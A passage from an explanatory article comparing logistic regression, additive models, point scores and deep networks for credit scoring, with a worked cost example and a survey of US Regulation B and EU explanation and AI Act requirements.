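Lipton questions whether linear models are readable. One test is simulatability, meaning a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The loan model passes because it needs only three multiplications, a sum and a sigmoid. A linear model with thousands of features fails, and a compact neural network could be easier to work through.

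Lipton's KDnuggets article *The Myth of Model Interpretability* gives the example of genomics, where a model can have a million features, with the evidence spread across all of them. A list of the largest weights would then describe little of what the model does.

A linear model may need heavily processed features to match the accuracy of a deep network, which usually works on raw or lightly processed data. Lipton cites work on medical records in which linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent network, which reads measurements in sequence, only by giving up features with an intuitive meaning. The weights of such a linear model apply to features that are themselves hard to interpret, so the model may be no easier to understand than the network.

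Neither problem affects a lender with twenty named features. Feature engineering doesn't always destroy meaning either, since a credit officer can still predict the sign of the weight on "missed payments in the past 12 months." If a linear model is unreadable, explanations of a network may be no better, because they can assign importance to suppressors. Lipton warns that such explanations can also be plausible but misleading, especially if developers tune them to satisfy users.

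The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to meaningful features, while Lipton objects mainly to features that have lost their meaning or are too numerous to read. Rudin and Lipton differ more on who should have to justify their choice of model. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Lipton worries that demands for transparency may reflect institutional bias against new methods, and that using simple models to win doctors' trust could hinder better care.

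Rudin's milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. This seems the better rule, because a hospital could still choose the black box but would know how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model instead.

### Additive models

A lender doesn't have to choose between one weight per feature and a deep network. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

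log-odds = β₀ + f₁(missed payments) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in job)

In the earlier job-tenure example, f₃ could fall and then rise again, a shape that a single weight can't represent. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds the curves step by step, with each step correcting some of the remaining error. It can also add terms for selected pairs of features. The validator reads a graph for each feature and each selected pair.

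These graphs need the same stability tests as weights. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that several additive models can predict about equally well but have differently shaped curves.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared EBMs with boosted trees on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial tests of interactions. The mean AUC was 0.919 for EBMs and 0.917 for each of two boosted-tree programs. On the 24 real datasets, EBMs averaged 0.908 and the better of the two programs 0.909. An EBM can recover nearly all the accuracy of boosted trees. But it looks for interacting pairs of features only after fitting a separate curve for each feature, so it may overlook a pair like the two switches, where neither feature predicts anything alone.

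*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports less favourable results for additive models. Boosted trees were clearly more accurate than an additive model on 5 of the paper's 10 classification datasets. Letting a feature's curve depend on the values of other features closed a median of 31% of the accuracy gap.

The gain over logistic regression also varies. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested seven readable classifiers on 79 datasets. EBMs had a slight lead, but the results for logistic regression and most of the others overlapped. Dataset properties such as sample size, number of features and class balance did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a lender has to test the methods on its own data.

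A logistic regression that matches boosted trees may no longer match the best network. In the credit benchmark by Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3's AUC was 0.014 higher than that of boosted trees.

### Point scores

An integer scoring system gives points for simple facts, so you can work out the risk by hand. Rudin shows one for predicting arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets 1 point for being 18 to 24 and another for having at least two earlier arrests, and loses a point for being 40 or over. Two further items concern other arrests. The published risks are 26.9% for 0 points, 50.0% for 1 and 73.1% for 2. These are the predictions of a logistic regression with an intercept of −1 and a weight of 1 per point, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by 2.72.

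According to Rudin, rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to give a less accurate score, so specialised software searches for good whole-number weights directly. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) instead builds a score from threshold rules such as "blood pressure above 140", without requiring whole-number points. It compares this score with the older scoring method AutoScore and two other models on 50 random splits of each dataset. The table gives the average AUCs.

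| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | New point score | AutoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (credit) | 0.789 | 0.801 | 0.776 | 0.764 |
| Cardio | 0.782 | 0.801 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.817 | 0.801 |
| UK Biobank | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.743 | 0.720 |

The new score used 17 rules on average, and AutoScore used 41. On the credit data, the new score was 0.013 behind logistic regression, which was 0.012 behind boosted trees. A lender whose computers do the arithmetic gains little from a point score. A point score makes more sense on a hospital ward, where a doctor may need to work out the risk at the bedside.

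### Using a black box to find what the weights miss

A more flexible model can also help the lender improve its logistic regression. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) fitted a logistic regression and trained boosted trees to predict its residuals from the features. Their hybrid model adds a share of the predicted residual to the logistic regression's probability. If the logistic regression had already captured every pattern, this addition would not improve its predictions.

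On Taiwanese credit card data, the correction raised the AUC from 0.719 to 0.776, about the same as boosted trees alone. On survey data from four East African countries, where the task was to predict who has a bank account, it raised the AUC by only 0.015, to 0.869. So the logistic regression was missing much more in Taiwan than in East Africa.

A lender can use a deep network to improve its logistic regression. The lender finds the borrowers for whom the two models disagree most and looks for the features that set those borrowers apart. It then adds a curved term or a product term for those features to the regression and tests it again. The final model can still have readable weights.

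Deploying the hybrid itself brings back part of the explanation problem. In the East African data, people with at most primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than others to get a prediction that depended heavily on the trees, and rural people were 18 points more likely than urban people. Part of these gaps comes from the study's measure, which divides the logistic probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction, so the same correction counts for more when the probability is low. Even so, a lender should check which applicants would get the least readable decisions.

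### Five questions for the lender

The lender can begin with the credit officer's list of expected signs, described earlier. If the officer can't give a sign for most features, the lender can check little by reading the weights and should choose between the models on accuracy, calibration and running costs.

If the features pass, the lender should add any curved terms and products of features that the residuals suggest to the logistic regression, then compare its accuracy with that of an additive model and the deep network. If the regression or the additive model matches the network's accuracy, the lender has no reason to give up a readable model.

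The lender then asks what each kind of error costs, since a default usually loses more money than turning away a good borrower. These costs also depend on how the lender uses the predictions. Baesens and colleagues point out that underestimating the overall default rate matters less in a model that only approves or rejects applicants than in one the lender uses to manage its total risk.

Next, the lender considers how the population might change. Rereading the weights won't reveal a change, as EuroSCORE showed, but staff can use them to work out which borrowers a known change will affect. If a recession makes long-serving employees as likely to lose their jobs as new ones, the weight on years in job needs rechecking. An outside company can also change the network it supplies, and Baesens and colleagues note that new weights or software may require fresh validation.

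Borrowers may also change their behavior to raise their scores. Lipton observes that they can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them any better at repaying. Publishing the weights makes this easier. Rudin argues that a score that can be manipulated this way was probably badly designed, and that improving one's score should require becoming more creditworthy. A lender can check each named feature against that standard before fitting the model.

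Finally, the lender has to know who is entitled to reasons for a decision and what form those reasons must take. The law determines part of this, but the lender can estimate the financial side first.

### A worked example

Suppose the lender gets 10,000 applications a year, 800 of them from people who would default. The AUC is 0.76 for the logistic regression and 0.78 for the network. The lender sets each model's cut-off so that it rejects 10% of the people who would repay. Each model then rejects 920 applicants who would repay, so the models differ only in how many defaulters they reject.

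To convert AUC into errors, assume that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This gives a d of 1.00 for the logistic regression and 1.09 for the network. The cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the repayers' average, so the share of defaulters caught is Φ(d − 1.28), or 38.9% for the logistic regression and 42.5% for the network. That is 311 and 340 people. The network avoids 29 more defaults a year, and at $5,000 each it saves $145,000.

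Suppose there is a 20% chance that the data contain a serious fault, such as a leak, that also affects the held-out loans. Reviewers would find 60% of such faults by reading the logistic regression's weights, but only 30% by running tests on the network. The chance of deploying a faulty model is then 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.06 higher with the network. If a fault causes 150 extra defaults in a year, roughly the effect of the AUC falling from 0.78 to 0.65, it costs $750,000. The added risk therefore has an expected cost of 0.06 × $750,000 = $45,000 a year, which still leaves the network better by $100,000 a year.

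The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Network's yearly saving | Expected yearly cost of extra faults | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $145,000 | $45,000 | Network |
| AUC gain of 0.005 instead of 0.02 | $35,000 | $45,000 | Logistic regression |
| A fault also brings $2 million in fines and compensation | $145,000 | $165,000 | Logistic regression |
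| 50% chance of a fault, and tests find none in the network | $145,000 | $225,000 | Logistic regression |
| Reviewers find 30% of faults in either model | $145,000 | $0 | Network |

With the other starting assumptions unchanged, the two models break even at an AUC gain of about 0.006. The earlier comparison of the same two AUCs on 2,500 held-out loans couldn't rule out a gain of zero, so a test of that size is too small to decide between the models.

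An additive model could also change the answer. Suppose it has an AUC of 0.775 and reviewers find as many faults in its curves as in the weights. The network then avoids about 7 more defaults a year than the additive model. This saves about $35,000, less than the $45,000 expected cost of extra faults, so the additive model is the better choice.

The detection rates are the least reliable numbers here because they are guesses. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. A lender can measure the detection rates by planting known faults in copies of both models and asking reviewers to find them. It can also count each model's actual errors at the cut-off on held-out loans instead of assuming normal distributions.

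In a hospital, a fault like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data could kill patients, so even a slightly better chance of finding it may outweigh a gain in AUC. But a less accurate model can also miss patients who then die, so even a small loss of accuracy may outweigh the better chance of finding a fault.

### Reasons for refused applicants in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system can give as reasons only the factors that system scored.

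The commentary allows more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender may, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. With logistic regression, we can read these factors from the earlier split of the score against the average borrower, where missed payments come first for our applicant.

Regulation B doesn't forbid deep networks, but a lender that uses one needs a reliable way to identify the main reasons for denying an applicant. If an explanation of the network names the wrong feature, the denial letter could give a false reason. Logistic regression avoids this error, though a suppressor variable can still produce a reason that is correct for the model but baffling to the applicant.

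### What the EU Court of Justice requires

In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and a complex formula isn't enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

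Sending the customer a list of logistic regression weights would therefore probably fail. Most people in the survey by Dervovic and colleagues couldn't work out the size of an effect from such a list. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

This is easy to calculate from the weights. Suppose the lender rejects anyone with a predicted probability of 0.2 or more, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.39. Our applicant's log-odds are −0.7, so they have to fall by 0.69. One fewer missed payment would lower them by 0.8, which is enough, and so is cutting debt from 40% to 17% of income. A lender can find such changes for a network by trying different inputs, so the ruling doesn't require readable weights.

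### Logistic regression and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, along with uses in employment, education and law enforcement. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

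Whether those duties will cover logistic regression is disputed. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". In *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system*, a report on the guidelines' first publication, Bertuzzi (2025) interpreted this as excluding systems based on logistic regression.

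In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that a logistic regression used to make decisions about people remains covered. The European Commission's examples give this reading some support. The excluded optimisation systems it lists include ones that speed up weather simulations or share satellite bandwidth, and the excluded "simple prediction" systems it lists mostly predict an average. The Commission's guidelines also count learning from labelled examples as an AI technique, and this is how a lender fits a logistic regression.

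The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A lender would therefore take a legal risk if it chose logistic regression to avoid the high-risk duties. It would still owe its customers the explanations required in case C-203/22, because that duty comes from data protection law and applies whether or not the model counts as AI.
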